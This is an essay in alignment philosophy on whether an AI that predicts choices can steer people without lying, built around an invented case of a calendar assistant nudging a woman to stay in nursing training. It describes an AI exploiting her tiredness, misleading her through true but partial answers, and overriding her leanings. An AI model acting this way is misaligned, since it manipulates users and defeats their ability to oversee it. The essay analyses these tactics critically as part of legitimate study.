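# Preserving human autonomy when a powerful system can predict and shape what people choose

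## How a system that predicts choices can steer them

Autonomy means governing one's life by one's own choices and values. The familiar ways to take it from someone are to lie to them, force them or tamper with their brain. An AI system has another way to do this if it can forecast what a person will choose in each set of circumstances it could create. It can then create the circumstances in which the person picks whatever its objective favours. The person still picks, without being lied to or threatened, and may well end up with an option they would approve of after long thought. It is hard to say whether the choice is still theirs.

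A system with this ability is a *predictive system*. It is *steering* a person when it selects their circumstances because of the choice it predicts those circumstances will produce. The opposite is a *neutral arrangement*, in which the system selects circumstances without using any prediction of the person's choice. An example is a reminder sent at nine every morning because nine is the default setting.

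The problem matters to AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people want, because many proposals there amount to having the AI help people reach their goals. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of brain-like AI, explains that this is complicated because people's goals are only partly settled and an AI can shift them. It is very hard to draw a principled line between good shifts, which people call counsel, and bad ones, which people call manipulation.

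One could draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable steering at what the person would approve of on reflection. A person's *reflective self* is that person as they would be with more knowledge, more time to think and better self-understanding. *Reflective endorsement* is the approval someone gives, or would give, to a choice or desire after such reflection. Philosophers disagree about how much such approval can establish. On the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account, free will depends only on how a person's psychology is structured when they act. *Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr, 2018) reports critics' objection that a manipulated person could also have the structure this account requires.

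### Mara's decision

The following example and its numbers are invented. Mara must decide whether to finish her nursing training or take a job in another city. An AI system runs her calendar and messages. It compares four arrangements and predicts how likely she is to stay in training under each.

| Arrangement | What the system does | Chance that Mara stays | Chance of an outcome that her reflective self favours |
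|---|---|---|---|
| A | Keeps to a neutral arrangement | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| B | Books lunch with a former classmate | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| C | Books the lunch and times the job reminder for a tired evening | 0.97 | 0.876 |
| D | Alters what Mara wants directly | 0.99 | 0.892 |

D is direct goal modification, which means changing what a person wants by acting on the brain or mind itself rather than through what the person perceives and considers. A calendar doesn't give a system that kind of access, so the table includes D only for comparison.

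The system goes through four steps.

1. It models Mara. Her old messages and her past decisions are evidence of how she responds to company, to tiredness, to deadlines.
2. It lists the circumstances that it could bring about. With control of a calendar and an inbox these are modest: who she has lunch with, and at what hour a message reaches her.
3. It predicts her choice under each of them. A single forecast ("Mara will probably stay") would be no use here, because the system needs one forecast per arrangement, so that it can compare them.
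4. It selects the arrangement that scores best under its objective.

The first three steps change nothing in Mara's week. The steering happens in step 4, when the predictions become the reason for booking the lunch.

Which arrangement scores best depends on the objective, so take a benevolent one: the system is to make it as likely as possible that Mara ends up with the option that her reflective self favours. It does not know for certain which option that is. It is 90% confident that her reflective self favours staying and puts 10% on leaving. Things can therefore come out right in two ways: she stays and staying was right for her, or she leaves and leaving was right for her. Write $p$ for the chance that she stays and $q$ for the system's confidence that her reflective self favours staying. The chance of an endorsed outcome is

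$$qp + (1-q)(1-p).$$

Under A this is $0.9 \times 0.55 + 0.1 \times 0.45 = 0.54$. The same calculation gives 0.74 for B, 0.876 for C and 0.892 for D, so a system that maximised this figure would never choose A.

With $q$ at 0.9, the formula simplifies to $0.1 + 0.8p$. The score rises linearly with the chance that Mara stays, so the system gains from any added certainty about her choice. This would also be true at 51% confidence, though the gain would be smaller. (Below 50% the ranking flips, and the system would choose the arrangement most likely to make her leave.) A slight lean in the system's estimate is therefore enough for it to make her choice nearly certain. The system's estimate leaves a 10% chance that leaving is right for her, yet under C she leaves only 3% of the time. If leaving is right for her, she has a 45% chance of leaving under A and a 3% chance under C.

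The calculation also assumes that, once the arrangement is in place, Mara's choice is unrelated to what her reflective self favours. This probably underestimates A, because if she thinks well, she will be more likely to leave when leaving is right. But even if she left in every such case, A's chance of a good outcome would be at most 0.65, because she would still leave in many cases where staying was right. On these numbers there is a real case for steering her, and anyone who objects to C has to explain what justifies accepting that reduction in the chance of a good outcome.

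Moving from A to D raises the score by 0.352, and C alone accounts for 0.336 of that, or about 95%. A system that can book lunches and time messages can raise the score nearly as much as it could by changing what Mara wants.

### Steering with true statements

Everything Mara is told under C is true. The classmate is real and gives her own opinion. The job exists, and the reminder describes it accurately and reaches Mara in time for her to accept. A rule that the system must never deceive her would therefore not prohibit C.

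Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, gives an example in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018). Corrigibility is, roughly, an AI's being helpful to its user while keeping the user in control. In the example, an ageing billionaire is writing his will and asks his valet for the family albums, to look through while he divides his money among his grandnephews. He will not have time for all of them, so the valet can skew his memories and his decision by putting a few flattering or unflattering pictures of one grandnephew on top, even though every photograph is genuine. Armstrong thinks the valet should bring a representative cross-section or, better, ask what criteria the billionaire wants to use and choose pictures to suit them. He also doubts that a list of forbidden techniques could ever be complete. The list could include tricks, threats and emotional abuse, but a system that could talk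 anyone into anything during a pleasant hour's conversation would not need them.

Paul Christiano, whose proposals Armstrong was criticising, suggested a check in the discussion under the post. You could ask the AI what it is trying to achieve in the conversation. If it says it is trying to get you to believe something, you can tell it to stop. To hide this, it would have to lie outright, which further questions might expose. Armstrong replied that it is trivial to mislead someone with truthful answers. The valet could say, without lying, that he is helping the billionaire write the will as well as he can. Similarly, if Mara asked why the reminder came tonight, her system could truthfully answer that she has a decision to make this week. Christiano's check would work on a system that answers fully, but getting full answers is then the difficulty.

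### Why a knowing assistant cannot avoid influence

In *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*, Armstrong argues that no capable assistant could stop influencing Mara's decision altogether, though demanding this is a natural reaction to C. He developed the idea with Rebecca Gorman.

Armstrong builds his argument on a historical case. On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites reported five incoming nuclear missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the man watching the system, disobeyed orders by not passing the report on. Armstrong then varies the story. In the first version, Petrov has decided but we don't yet know what he chose, and in the second, he has yet to decide. Neither change seems to affect how free he is, since his freedom should not depend on how much somebody else knows. In the third, we learn that he would have decided differently if he had eaten eggs that morning instead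 of porridge, which is more unsettling because the cause is specific and rather silly. In the fourth, someone gives him porridge on purpose to determine his choice, and in the fifth, a man with a gun makes him keep quiet. Armstrong calls the fourth case manipulation and the fifth coercion, and wants an AI to avoid both. He notes that the gun doesn't change Petrov's inner capacity to choose, since he can still pass on the warning and die. Part of what people care about when they talk about free will must therefore lie in a person's surroundings.

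Armstrong thinks coercion, which narrows a person's options, is easier to define than manipulation and so easier to avoid. Manipulating Petrov through his breakfast is harder to avoid because somebody has to decide what he eats. A capable AI will often know what he would decide in given circumstances and how to change that decision. If the AI is his butler, it must either serve him breakfast or let him go hungry, which would also affect him. Letting Petrov pick the meal doesn't solve the problem because, as a footnote to the post points out, he would be picking from the options available that morning. Armstrong considers it foolish to try to constrain an AI by keeping it ignorant.

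In Mara's case, the job reminder plays the role of breakfast. It either reaches her at some hour or doesn't reach her at all, and her system can predict what would follow in each case. The 0.55 under A depends on circumstances as much as the 0.97 under C does, and no number describes what Mara "really" tends to choose apart from her circumstances.

But Armstrong's argument establishes less than a defender of C needs. It shows that the butler's breakfast will influence Petrov and that the butler will know how, but not that the butler must choose the breakfast for its effect on the decision. A butler who serves porridge because the eggs have run out knowingly influences Petrov without steering him. Armstrong's own remedy, which he calls a form of indifference, starts from this distinction.

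Some readers of the post doubted that knowledge could be so harmless. One imagined an adult handing a child what looks like a water pistol but fires a chemical round. The child pulls the trigger freely, but the adult, who foresaw this, is still responsible for the deaths. The better the adult can predict the child, the more the adult is to blame. This is right, and similarly, a system that knows what Mara is likely to lose from A bears some responsibility for choosing A. But the example doesn't settle whether the choice is Mara's own, because the adult can be fully to blame whether or not the child acted freely.

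Another reader thought that a well-aligned AI ought to give Petrov the porridge deliberately. The reader argued that people hire psychotherapists, teachers and fitness instructors to change them for the better, so an AI should be able to fill these roles too. Armstrong agreed that saving the world is a clearly good case, but replied that some people, including him, value a certain level of non-manipulation, and that he was trying to pin down this instinct. The comparison with therapists is also weaker than it looks, because a patient knows that the therapist is working on them and has usually asked for it, whereas Mara asked for someone to keep her calendar.

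### Being predicted, being influenced and being steered

The system *predicts* Mara when it forecasts her choice. If it then did nothing, her week would go as it would have gone anyway. *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do* argues that you are still the reason for your decision even if a simulation of your behaviour exists. The system *influences* Mara when something it does makes a difference to her choice, and it can do this without predicting anything. A crude scheduling program that sends every reminder at nine in the evening would also reach her when she is tired.

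A system steers someone only if it influences them because of a prediction about how that will affect their choice. One way to test for this is to ask what the system would have done if its prediction had been different. Suppose it had predicted that lunch with the classmate would make Mara more likely to leave. If it would then have dropped the lunch, the lunch was steering. If it would still have booked the lunch, perhaps because Mara had asked to see her old friends more often, the lunch was a neutral arrangement. The lunch would affect Mara the same way in either case, so she could not tell from attending it whether she was being steered.

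Ordinary people seem to draw a similar line between prediction and manipulation. Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter, in *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'* (2014), gave participants stories about future brain imaging that predicts every decision perfectly. Most still attributed free will to the people in the stories, except where the technology also allowed manipulation. The results were similar when the predictions came from mindreaders instead of scanners. Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols, in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics* (2017), reused two of the stories word for word. In one, neuroscientists correctly predict a voter's choice for governor, and in the other they manipulate her into it. Of the 102 people whose answers were analysed, 94% of those who read about the prediction said she had chosen freely, and 100% of those who read about the manipulation said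 she had not.

Rose and colleagues checked the 94% by also asking whether the voter could have done otherwise after the brain activity that revealed her choice. According to the story she could not, yet 69% of those who called her free said that she could have, and 84% said that she could still have changed her mind once she became aware of her choice. Many participants had apparently misread the story, so their answers are poor evidence that people accept perfect prediction of a free choice. A second experiment suggested that they misread it because they had already judged her free. The gap between prediction and manipulation still holds, because it appears in both experiments. We can't infer from it where people would place C, because the experiments compared pure prediction with outright manipulation and didn't ask about a well-timed reminder.

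### Why determinism alone does not settle the matter

One quick way to dismiss the whole problem is to appeal to determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. If determinism is true, causes outside Mara fixed her decision long before any software took charge of her calendar, and the system has only replaced one set of outside causes with another. The manipulation argument in philosophy makes the same comparison, but it starts from the claim that a manipulated person is not free. It adds that determinism is no different from manipulation in any way that matters, and concludes that nobody is free if determinism is true.

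Both arguments assume that manipulation is like determinism, and there are good reasons to reject that assumption. *Defusing Existential and Universal Threats to Compatibilism* (2022), which defends the view that free will and determinism can coexist, points out that determinism applies to every feature of the universe, while manipulation targets only some people. In Mara's case, determinism, if it is true, holds equally under A and C, so it can't explain why C seems worse or show that C is no worse.

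In *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, Deery and Nahmias argue that determinism does not imply that perfect prediction is possible in any world with laws of nature like ours. Mara's system only needs forecasts good enough to rank four arrangements. It could make those even in a world with a fair amount of chance, so it requires neither perfect prediction nor determinism.

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes argues that the everyday idea of manipulation depends on a false picture of the will as uncaused. When Bob deceives someone about what a button does and they press it, we trace the act back to Bob's will and stop there, as though nothing had caused his will. The better a system can model a person, the less sense this picture makes, because the system can identify what causes even the person's deepest desires. Byrnes compares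 influencing a person you understand this well to balancing a pile of rocks, where nobody wonders whether they are letting the rocks express themselves. He expects that an advanced AI would come to see people in much the same way, and that a desire not to manipulate them would then do little to restrain it. He observes that people who become good at influencing others mostly keep doing it and call it counsel or inspiration.

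Part of Byrnes's argument does not apply to steering as defined here. Whether the system used a prediction of Mara's choice when it picked the hour of the reminder is a fact about how the system works, however well it models her, and we can check it without believing in an uncaused will. But Byrnes does cast doubt on why this fact should matter. Something was going to cause Mara's decision anyway. If the decision is still hers when nobody selected the cause, we need a further argument to show that it isn't hers when the system did. That argument has to rest on how the outcome is connected to what Mara tries to do and what she would stand by.

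## How steering differs from changing a person's goals directly

Altering what Mara wants would raise the score her system can reach through her calendar and inbox by only 0.016. If steering is as bad as altering her wants, C is already out of bounds. If steering is harmless, a ban on altering her wants barely lowers the system's score and protects her from very little. Anyone judging such a system should therefore first ask whether it steers people's choices or changes what they want.

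### Five routes of influence

| Route | What it alters | Does the person's deliberation take part? | Can the person notice and resist? | Is it reversible? | Mara's case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving information | Beliefs | Yes | Yes, by checking the facts | Yes, through better information | The text of the job reminder |
| Arguing | Beliefs about what the facts count for | Yes, an argument works only through it | Yes, by answering back | Yes, through a better argument | The classmate's opinion, if she gives reasons for it |
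| Arranging circumstances | What the person meets, and when | Yes, on the material that the arrangement supplies | They notice the event, but perhaps not the reason for it | Usually, until they act on the choice | B |
| Exploiting a weakness | How well the person deliberates | Yes, but in worse condition | With difficulty, because the weakness affects their resistance too | The weakness may pass while the choice stands | C |
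| Direct goal modification | The wants themselves | No | Perhaps not at all | Only if someone intervenes again, which the person may no longer want | D |

Steering can use any of the first four routes, since a system can select facts and arguments, as well as lunches, for their predicted effect on a choice. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes a similar point about nutrition labels. Putting accurate labels on packages may lead people to choose by health when they would otherwise have chosen by taste.

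C combines two routes by adding the tired-evening reminder to B's lunch. The philosopher Joel Rudinow, whose work the entry discusses, defined manipulation as influence through deception or through playing on a supposed weakness. C plays on a weakness without deception.

A change to someone's goals is direct if it doesn't run through what the person perceives and considers. This test doesn't require separating the manipulation of situations from the manipulation of people, which the encyclopedia entry shows is hard to do. Its example is Shakespeare's Iago, who drops a handkerchief where it will make Othello jealous. Iago has only moved an object, yet he has tampered with Othello's mind as much as a liar would. He has not modified Othello's goals directly, because Othello learns of the handkerchief and draws a conclusion. Slipping a drug into Mara's coffee to make her dread moving would modify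 her goals directly, even though serving coffee is also a way of arranging her circumstances.

### Whether steering bypasses a person's reasoning

A popular view is that manipulation is wrong because it bypasses a person's capacity to weigh reasons. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), the philosopher Alfred Mele applies this idea to values. Roughly, he holds that a value is not autonomously someone's own if it came from a process that bypassed their control over their mental life, they can't in practice shed it, and they didn't arrange the process themselves. D fits this description if Mara can't shake off the new want.

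John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza focus on the mechanism behind an act, meaning whatever part of a person's psychology actually produces it. They hold that people have the control that moral responsibility requires if this mechanism is their own and responds to reasons. To respond to reasons, it must be able to produce a different act in some reasonable range of cases where there is good reason for one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on compatibilism illustrates this with Frank Zappa playing the banjo. If Jimi Hendrix walked in and asked him to play guitar, Zappa would switch. The example then adds a demon, Jerry Garcia, who will make Zappa stay on the banjo if he shows any sign of stopping. Zappa can no longer do anything else, but he never wavers, so the demon never acts. Fischer counts Zappa's playing as free because the process that produces it would have responded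 to Hendrix if the demon had not been there.

Under C, Mara reads the reminder, thinks about rent, exams and what her classmate told her, and decides to stay. If the job had paid three times as much, she might well have taken it, tired or not. The decision comes from her own mechanism, which responds to at least some reasons, so C seems to leave her with the control that Fischer and Ravizza require. D is different because her own thinking did not produce the new want. These accounts therefore treat C and D as different in kind, but they group C with an honest conversation. This is partly because Fischer and Ravizza ask whether a person is responsible for an act. Mara can be fully responsible for staying and still have a complaint against the system that chose that evening to send the reminder.

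A looser idea of bypassing might cover C, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation discusses several. If only hypnosis and subliminal advertising count, assuming they work as well as people imagine, then guilt trips and nagging are not manipulation. If every non-rational influence counts, then dressing up for a job interview is manipulation. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the person does not notice and could not easily notice. This definition covers C, since Mara sees the reminder but not the reason for its timing. It also covers B if she thinks the lunch is a coincidence. The definition is incomplete because it leaves out nagging, which is hard to miss, but it identifies something that B and C have in common.

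Other philosophers argue that manipulation need not bypass a person's reasoning. Moti Gorin defines it as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, and argues that it can work through a person's rational capacities. A politician who fills his speeches with biblical references to win over religious voters depends on those voters to infer that he is like them and to treat this as a reason to vote for him. Massimo Renzo goes further and thinks manipulators exploit a person's ability to act on reasons, so that the person fails to do what they have reason to do, or does it for the wrong reason.

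Renzo's account fits C well. If staying is right for Mara, C gets her to do the right thing partly because she was too tired to picture the alternative. This is a problem even though the system is meant to serve her interests. In Renzo's view, someone who manipulates you towards a goal of your own still doesn't treat you as free to choose whether and how to pursue it.

The encyclopedia entry points out that accounts of this kind don't settle which reasons matter. If they are the reasons Mara would recognise on reflection, C improves the match between her choice and her reasons, since it makes an outcome she would endorse more likely than B does. But it does this only because the system has guessed her reasons, and she responds to them less well than she would when rested. The tired evening is not itself a reason to stay, and on the numbers given it would push her towards staying just as strongly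 if leaving were right for her. In a judgment about autonomy, her own response to her reasons has to count for more than whether her choice matches them.

B is better on this view, because the classmate gives Mara considerations that she could weigh in any state. On Michael Klenk's account, however, B is manipulative, even though the lunch happens to inform her. He thinks manipulators are careless about whether their method reveals reasons to the other person. Mara's system ranks the lunch only by its predicted effect on her staying, and would have booked an evening with someone dull if the predicted effect had been greater. Klenk's account also has the advantage of applying to software without our first having to decide whether software has intentions.

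### The value change problem

All of this concerns a single decision, and C may leave Mara's values unchanged. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, alignment researcher Nora Ammann considers how values change over time. She argues that human values are malleable, that some changes are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems can increasingly affect how values change. A system can therefore do harm by causing illegitimate changes or by preventing legitimate ones.

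Ammann judges the legitimacy of a value change by how it comes about, rather than by whether the new values are better, because the change also alters the standard by which the person would judge them. She compares people who all come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely until he learns to appreciate it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and psychoactive substances to make its members love it. Most people would object only to what happened to Elsa, even though she and Daniel end up with the same taste.

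Ammann attributes the difference to how self-determined the process is, especially whether the person can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any point, and he had what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls a proleptic reason, an early and partial grasp of a value he couldn't yet fully appreciate. The cult's methods undermined Elsa's ability to change course, even if she freely chose to attend the first few meetings. Ammann adds a harder case, Finley, who becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender system keeps recommending videos about it. Finley didn't set out to love jazz, and compulsive viewing may have weakened their ability to stop, but nobody coerced them. Ammann thinks the case has features of both legitimate and illegitimate change.

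If Mara's system steered her like this for a year, her case would be most like Finley's. She could cancel any lunch, but she could hardly redirect a process she didn't know was happening. Unlike Daniel, she would also have no inkling that the process had something to offer her.

A system could also leave a person's present values untouched and still interfere with how that person would have developed. Ammann imagines George, who asks an AI assistant to suggest a new hobby. If the assistant optimises for the values George already has, he becomes less likely to discover something he doesn't yet know how to value. C has the same fault. Living in another city might teach Mara to care about things she has never considered, and under C she has a 3% chance of finding out.

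One reader of the sequence thought that people overstate how bad value shifts are, since people constantly take on the values of new social groups. They pretend to hold these values at first, then come to hold them sincerely because the pretence is hard to keep up under scrutiny. Few people plan how their friends will influence them, so it is hard to say how much self-determination a legitimate change needs. The contrast between Daniel and Elsa still remains, and the same reader agreed that some changes are illegitimate.

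That reader also considered a rival criterion, under which a change is illegitimate if something breaches the boundary of the body and rearranges the brain. An iron rod through the skull and heroin both meet this criterion. But antidepressants also alter the brain, and few people would call a depressed patient's recovery illegitimate. Perhaps the difference is that the patient takes them voluntarily, but a patient could also voluntarily take antidepressants that unexpectedly cause schizophrenia. Requiring people to foresee the consequences may not be enough either. Someone could knowingly choose a pill that comes with a million dollars and makes them 1% more like a mass murderer, and so more willing to take the next one. The reader didn't claim to have an answer. These cases show that direct goal modification need not be wrong when the person chooses it, and that choosing the first step may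 not be enough to make the last one legitimate.

Another reader argued that an illegitimate change could still be acceptable, using the example of a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. If both you and your reflective self want to cross, losing the ability to turn back is not a strong objection. Ammann saw the appeal, but doubted that there is a single reflective self, and asked how anyone could act on its opinion without knowing it. She accepted that her criterion would sometimes forbid good changes, such as pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, but thought that giving up legitimacy risked much worse. The bridge is a fair counterexample if the walker knows about it before setting out, but it does less to justify a system deciding on its own that Mara should cross.

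### Whether the difference collapses for a strong predictor

On any one evening, C works through Mara's deliberation and D does not. According to the collapse argument, this difference stops mattering once the predictor is strong enough and has enough time. The argument resembles Derk Pereboom's four-case argument about free will, which the supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* sets out. In the first case, manipulators stimulate a man's brain to cause his every decision, including a murder. In the second, they program him in advance, and he lives a seemingly normal life until the murder. In the third, strong indoctrination in childhood and youth replaces the programming. In the fourth, he grows up normally in a world where determinism is true. Pereboom finds no relevant difference between each case and the next, so he concludes that if the man is not responsible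 in the first case, he is not responsible in the last.

A similar series of cases leads from D to steering. Altering Mara's brain slightly each week for a year, instead of all at once, seems no better than D. Now suppose the system produced the same weekly change by selecting whom she sees, what she reads and which shifts she works. She would end the year with the same values, because the system selected events that would produce them. If the year of brain alterations was wrong because the system decided what she would care about, then steering her for a year looks wrong for the same reason.

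An invented example shows how little each week needs to contribute. Let $w$ be the weight that Mara gives to nursing when it competes with other things she wants, and let it start at 0.50. The system aims for 0.90, and each week's circumstances close 3% of the remaining gap:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + 0.03\,(0.90 - w_t), \qquad w_t = 0.90 - 0.40 \times 0.97^t.$$

The first week moves the weight by 0.012, and later weeks move it by less. The weight passes 0.70, halfway to the target, in week 23, and reaches about 0.82 after 52 weeks. Each lunch changes her values only slightly, but the combined effect after a year is most of what a direct change to 0.90 would have produced.

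There is good evidence that circumstances and choices can change what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, mainly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. Mara, who starts out nearly undecided, would probably be susceptible to this effect. The paper also cites an experiment with 689,003 Facebook users in which altering people's feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. None of this shows that anyone can move a chosen value to a chosen target at a steady rate. The collapse argument assumes a predictor that can do so, so for existing systems it is a warning about where better prediction might lead.

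Philosophers disagree about where, if anywhere, to stop a series like Pereboom's. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom reports that Fischer stops it after the first case. On Fischer's view, direct and immediate manipulation removes responsibility because the mechanism is not the man's own, but designing him at the start of his life does not. Applied to Mara, this would separate the year of brain alterations from the year of lunches, since the lunches work through her own mechanism. Harry Frankfurt holds instead that if a manipulator gave someone a whole new character, that person would still be responsible for the choices that followed, because it makes no difference whether nature or another person supplied the causes. So even if steering and direct modification are alike, it doesn't follow that both are wrong. The collapse argument also needs the premise that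 D is wrong. Frankfurt's view gives us no reason to drop that premise, since Mara could be responsible for her later choices even if the system had wronged her.

### Replies to the collapse argument

Steering gives Mara 52 weeks to notice and refuse, while D could be over before she knew about it. But she is unlikely to notice a change of 0.012, and by week 23 the person who would have to object has already undergone half of the intended change. A strong predictor could also avoid any arrangement it expected her to resist.

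If Mara compared her values each week with the previous week's, she would never find a change above 0.012, but if she compared them with a record she had made in week 0, she would see the total change pass 0.10 in week 10. Kanwal and Tran propose limiting both the speed of preference change and its total, by comparing the person's preferences with how they would have developed under a baseline policy. A speed limit of 0.02 a week would allow all of Mara's drift, so only the limit on the total could restrict it. They acknowledge that the right baseline depends on the setting, and suggest that in education it might be what a human tutor would have done.

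A second reply is that Mara has friends and books that the system didn't choose, and these may pull her the other way. Suppose that each week they close 3% of the gap back to 0.50 while the system closes 3% of the gap to 0.90. Her weight then reaches about 0.69 after a year and levels off at 0.70. Outside influences give her real protection against a system that controls only a few lunches, but not against one that can predict those influences and crowd them out. The strength of the protection therefore depends on how much of her life the system arranges.

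As with Petrov's breakfast, the fact that something was going to shape Mara's values anyway doesn't justify steering them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation gives the example of Jones, who is bound to bump into people on a crowded subway train, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for the same job out of the door.

Finally, steering may be reversible, but direct modification sometimes is too, as when a patient stops taking a drug and its effects wear off. If the system stopped after a year and Mara's ordinary life closed 3% of the gap back to 0.50 each week, her weight would fall from 0.82 to about 0.57 in the following year. But ordinary life may not have that effect, and she might have turned down the job in the meantime. The bigger problem is that somebody has to want the system to stop, and with a weight of 0.82, Mara may be glad of the lunches.

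Only the first reply holds up against a strong predictor, and only if Mara knows what the system is doing and can stop it. On a single evening, C still differs in kind from D because under C she decides with the wants she already had. Over a year, that difference protects her much less. An antidepressant she takes knowingly and can give up leaves her more in charge of her values than fifty-two lunches she believes are coincidences.

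## Testing whether the outcome still depends on the person

Turning down a lunch gives Mara little say over her career if the system responds to every refusal with something else that keeps her in training. *Dependence* is how much an outcome would have differed if the person had chosen or tried differently. In *Free to Optimize*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) argued that help can destroy this dependence, and that a larger gift may destroy less of it than a smaller one.

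Yudkowsky, who writes on AI alignment, was asking what would happen to people if a far more capable agent looked after them. Human helpers can't predict another person's life in fine detail, so they leave that person plenty to decide, but a superintelligence might leave nothing. People might also stop trying once they knew help would always come, as some heirs to large trust funds do. Hiding the help could keep them trying, but Yudkowsky rejects this because people want to steer their own lives, not just believe they do. In the comments, Toby Ord asked whether two situations could differ in this way if the person's brain state were the same in both. Yudkowsky answered that they could, since someone in love with a real person has something that someone in love with a convincing puppet lacks. Mara could likewise lose her say over her career without feeling any different.

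### A small gift and a large one

In Yudkowsky's example, an AI predicts that you will earn $999,750 if it leaves you alone. To make sure you end up with at least $1,000,000, it gives you $250, and you earn the rest. If it had predicted that you would do nothing, it would have given you the full $1,000,000. He compares this policy with a flat gift of $1,000,000, which you get regardless of the prediction.

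| What the AI does | Your total with full effort | Your total with no effort | What your effort adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives nothing | $999,750 | $0 | $999,750 |
| Tops you up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Gives a flat $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |

Under the top-up policy, someone the AI expects to earn $400,000 gets $600,000, and someone it expects to earn $400,001 gets $599,999, so each dollar earned cancels a dollar of the gift. The flat gift is 4,000 times the size of the $250, but each dollar you earn still leaves you a dollar richer, so your effort is worth as much as it would be with no AI. Yudkowsky's preferred kind of help, a world with stable rules that people can learn and use, would also preserve this link between effort and outcome.

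One commenter thought the AI's help should be measured by asking what you would have made without it. By that measure, the top-up gave you very little. This is a fair way to measure how much the AI helped, but it doesn't measure how much your own effort mattered.

### Which counterfactual counts

Yudkowsky presents the dispute as a conversation between two speakers. The first holds the gift fixed. The AI gives you $250 and leaves, so if you had then done no work, you would have ended up with $250. He concludes that you made 99.975% of the money yourself. The second speaker holds fixed the policy that produced the gift. If you had been going to do no work, the AI would have foreseen it and given you $1,000,000. On this view, you would have ended up with $1,000,000 whatever you did, and your attempt to steer your future was an illusion.

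The policy speaker bases this on his answer to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects you to take that box alone and leave an open box containing a thousand dollars. You choose after it has filled the boxes. The policy speaker takes only the closed box because people who do so get the million, even though their choice can't change what is inside. He reasons the same way about work, since deciding to be idle is correlated with receiving a large gift, even though the gift comes before the decision.

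He doesn't think determinism makes his effort pointless in the way an AI does when it picks the outcome before he can decide. Under determinism, physical causes still produce the outcome through his decision, which the AI leaves out.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), there is no consensus on which facts to hold fixed when we ask what someone could have done. In its example, Keyne hands his wallet to a mugger. He could have refused if we hold fixed only that he controlled his arm and understood the threat, but not if we also hold fixed that he was rational and valued his life far more than his money.

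In the money example, the speakers' answers can be put on one scale. If the AI always recognises someone who is going to work, but recognises someone who is going to be idle only 95% of the time and otherwise hands them $250, idle people end up with about $950,000 on average, so working is worth about $50,000. If the AI never recognised idleness, working would be worth the gift speaker's $999,750, and if it always did, working would be worth nothing. The gift speaker would still be right that once the $250 has changed hands, being idle costs the full $999,750, however good the forecast was, and someone who has just received $250 needs to know that. But anyone judging the AI needs to know how it treats people who choose differently, so they need to hold its policy fixed when comparing the choices.

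Suppose the AI gives you $1,000,000 because it wants you to end up with exactly $1,999,750. You get the same gift as under the flat policy and work just as hard, but the policy speaker thinks this AI has constrained you more. This alarms the gift speaker, who asks how an AI can help someone who cares about the exact algorithm behind its decisions as well as the decisions and their results. The policy speaker replies that sometimes only the result matters. If he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't care whether he or the AI found the cure. But in his own life, he cares how he gets to the result. He adds that the algorithm usually affects what the AI does, since an AI that wasn't aiming at a total would be very unlikely to give exactly $250.

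A commenter on *Free to Optimize* suggested it would be clearer to ask what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less hard. Another refined this by asking whether the final outcomes would differ in proportion to the difference in your actions. This simpler proposal removes most of what alarmed the gift speaker. An AI aiming at exactly $1,999,750 would give more to someone it expected to earn less, whereas an AI with a flat policy would not. We could tell which kind of AI we had by observing how it treats people who work more or less, without having to read its reasoning.

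The test has to be applied to a particular outcome. As another commenter pointed out, your choice under the top-up policy still decides whether you earn a fortune or live idly on one. Only the total is beyond your control, and someone who cared more about how they spent their days might not mind. For Mara, the outcome is whether she stays in training.

Yudkowsky thinks people's desire not to have an outside agent optimise their lives too hard is a real part of human morality, and that an AI ought to respect it. One commenter suggested that the desire evolved because most of the agents that tried to shape our ancestors' lives were selfish, and people who didn't resist would have ended up serving them. If so, the desire might wrongly lead people to resist a benevolent helper. But Mara can't easily check whether her system is benevolent, so she has much the same reason to resist as her ancestors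 had.

### Overturning Mara's leaning

Suppose that during the week Mara comes to lean one way or the other, and that she follows her leaning unless the system interferes. The dependence of her staying on her leaning is

$$P(\text{stay} \mid \text{leans to stay}) - P(\text{stay} \mid \text{leans to go}).$$

If the system leaves her leaning alone, the outcome's dependence on it is $1 - 0 = 1.00$. Suppose instead that the system reads her messages and acts only when it sees her leaning to go. It might prompt her mother to call, or hold back a landlord's reply until the flat is taken. If it overturns her leaning to go 95% of the time, the dependence falls to $1 - 0.95 = 0.05$. This is the top-up policy applied to a career, since the system adds whatever her inclination lacks.

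If Mara leans toward staying 55% of the time, as under A, her overall chance of staying is $0.55 + 0.45 \times 0.95 = 0.9775$. In that 55% of cases, the system does nothing and she stays for her own reasons. The outcome's dependence on her is still 0.05 in those cases, because it reflects what the system would have done if she had leaned toward leaving.

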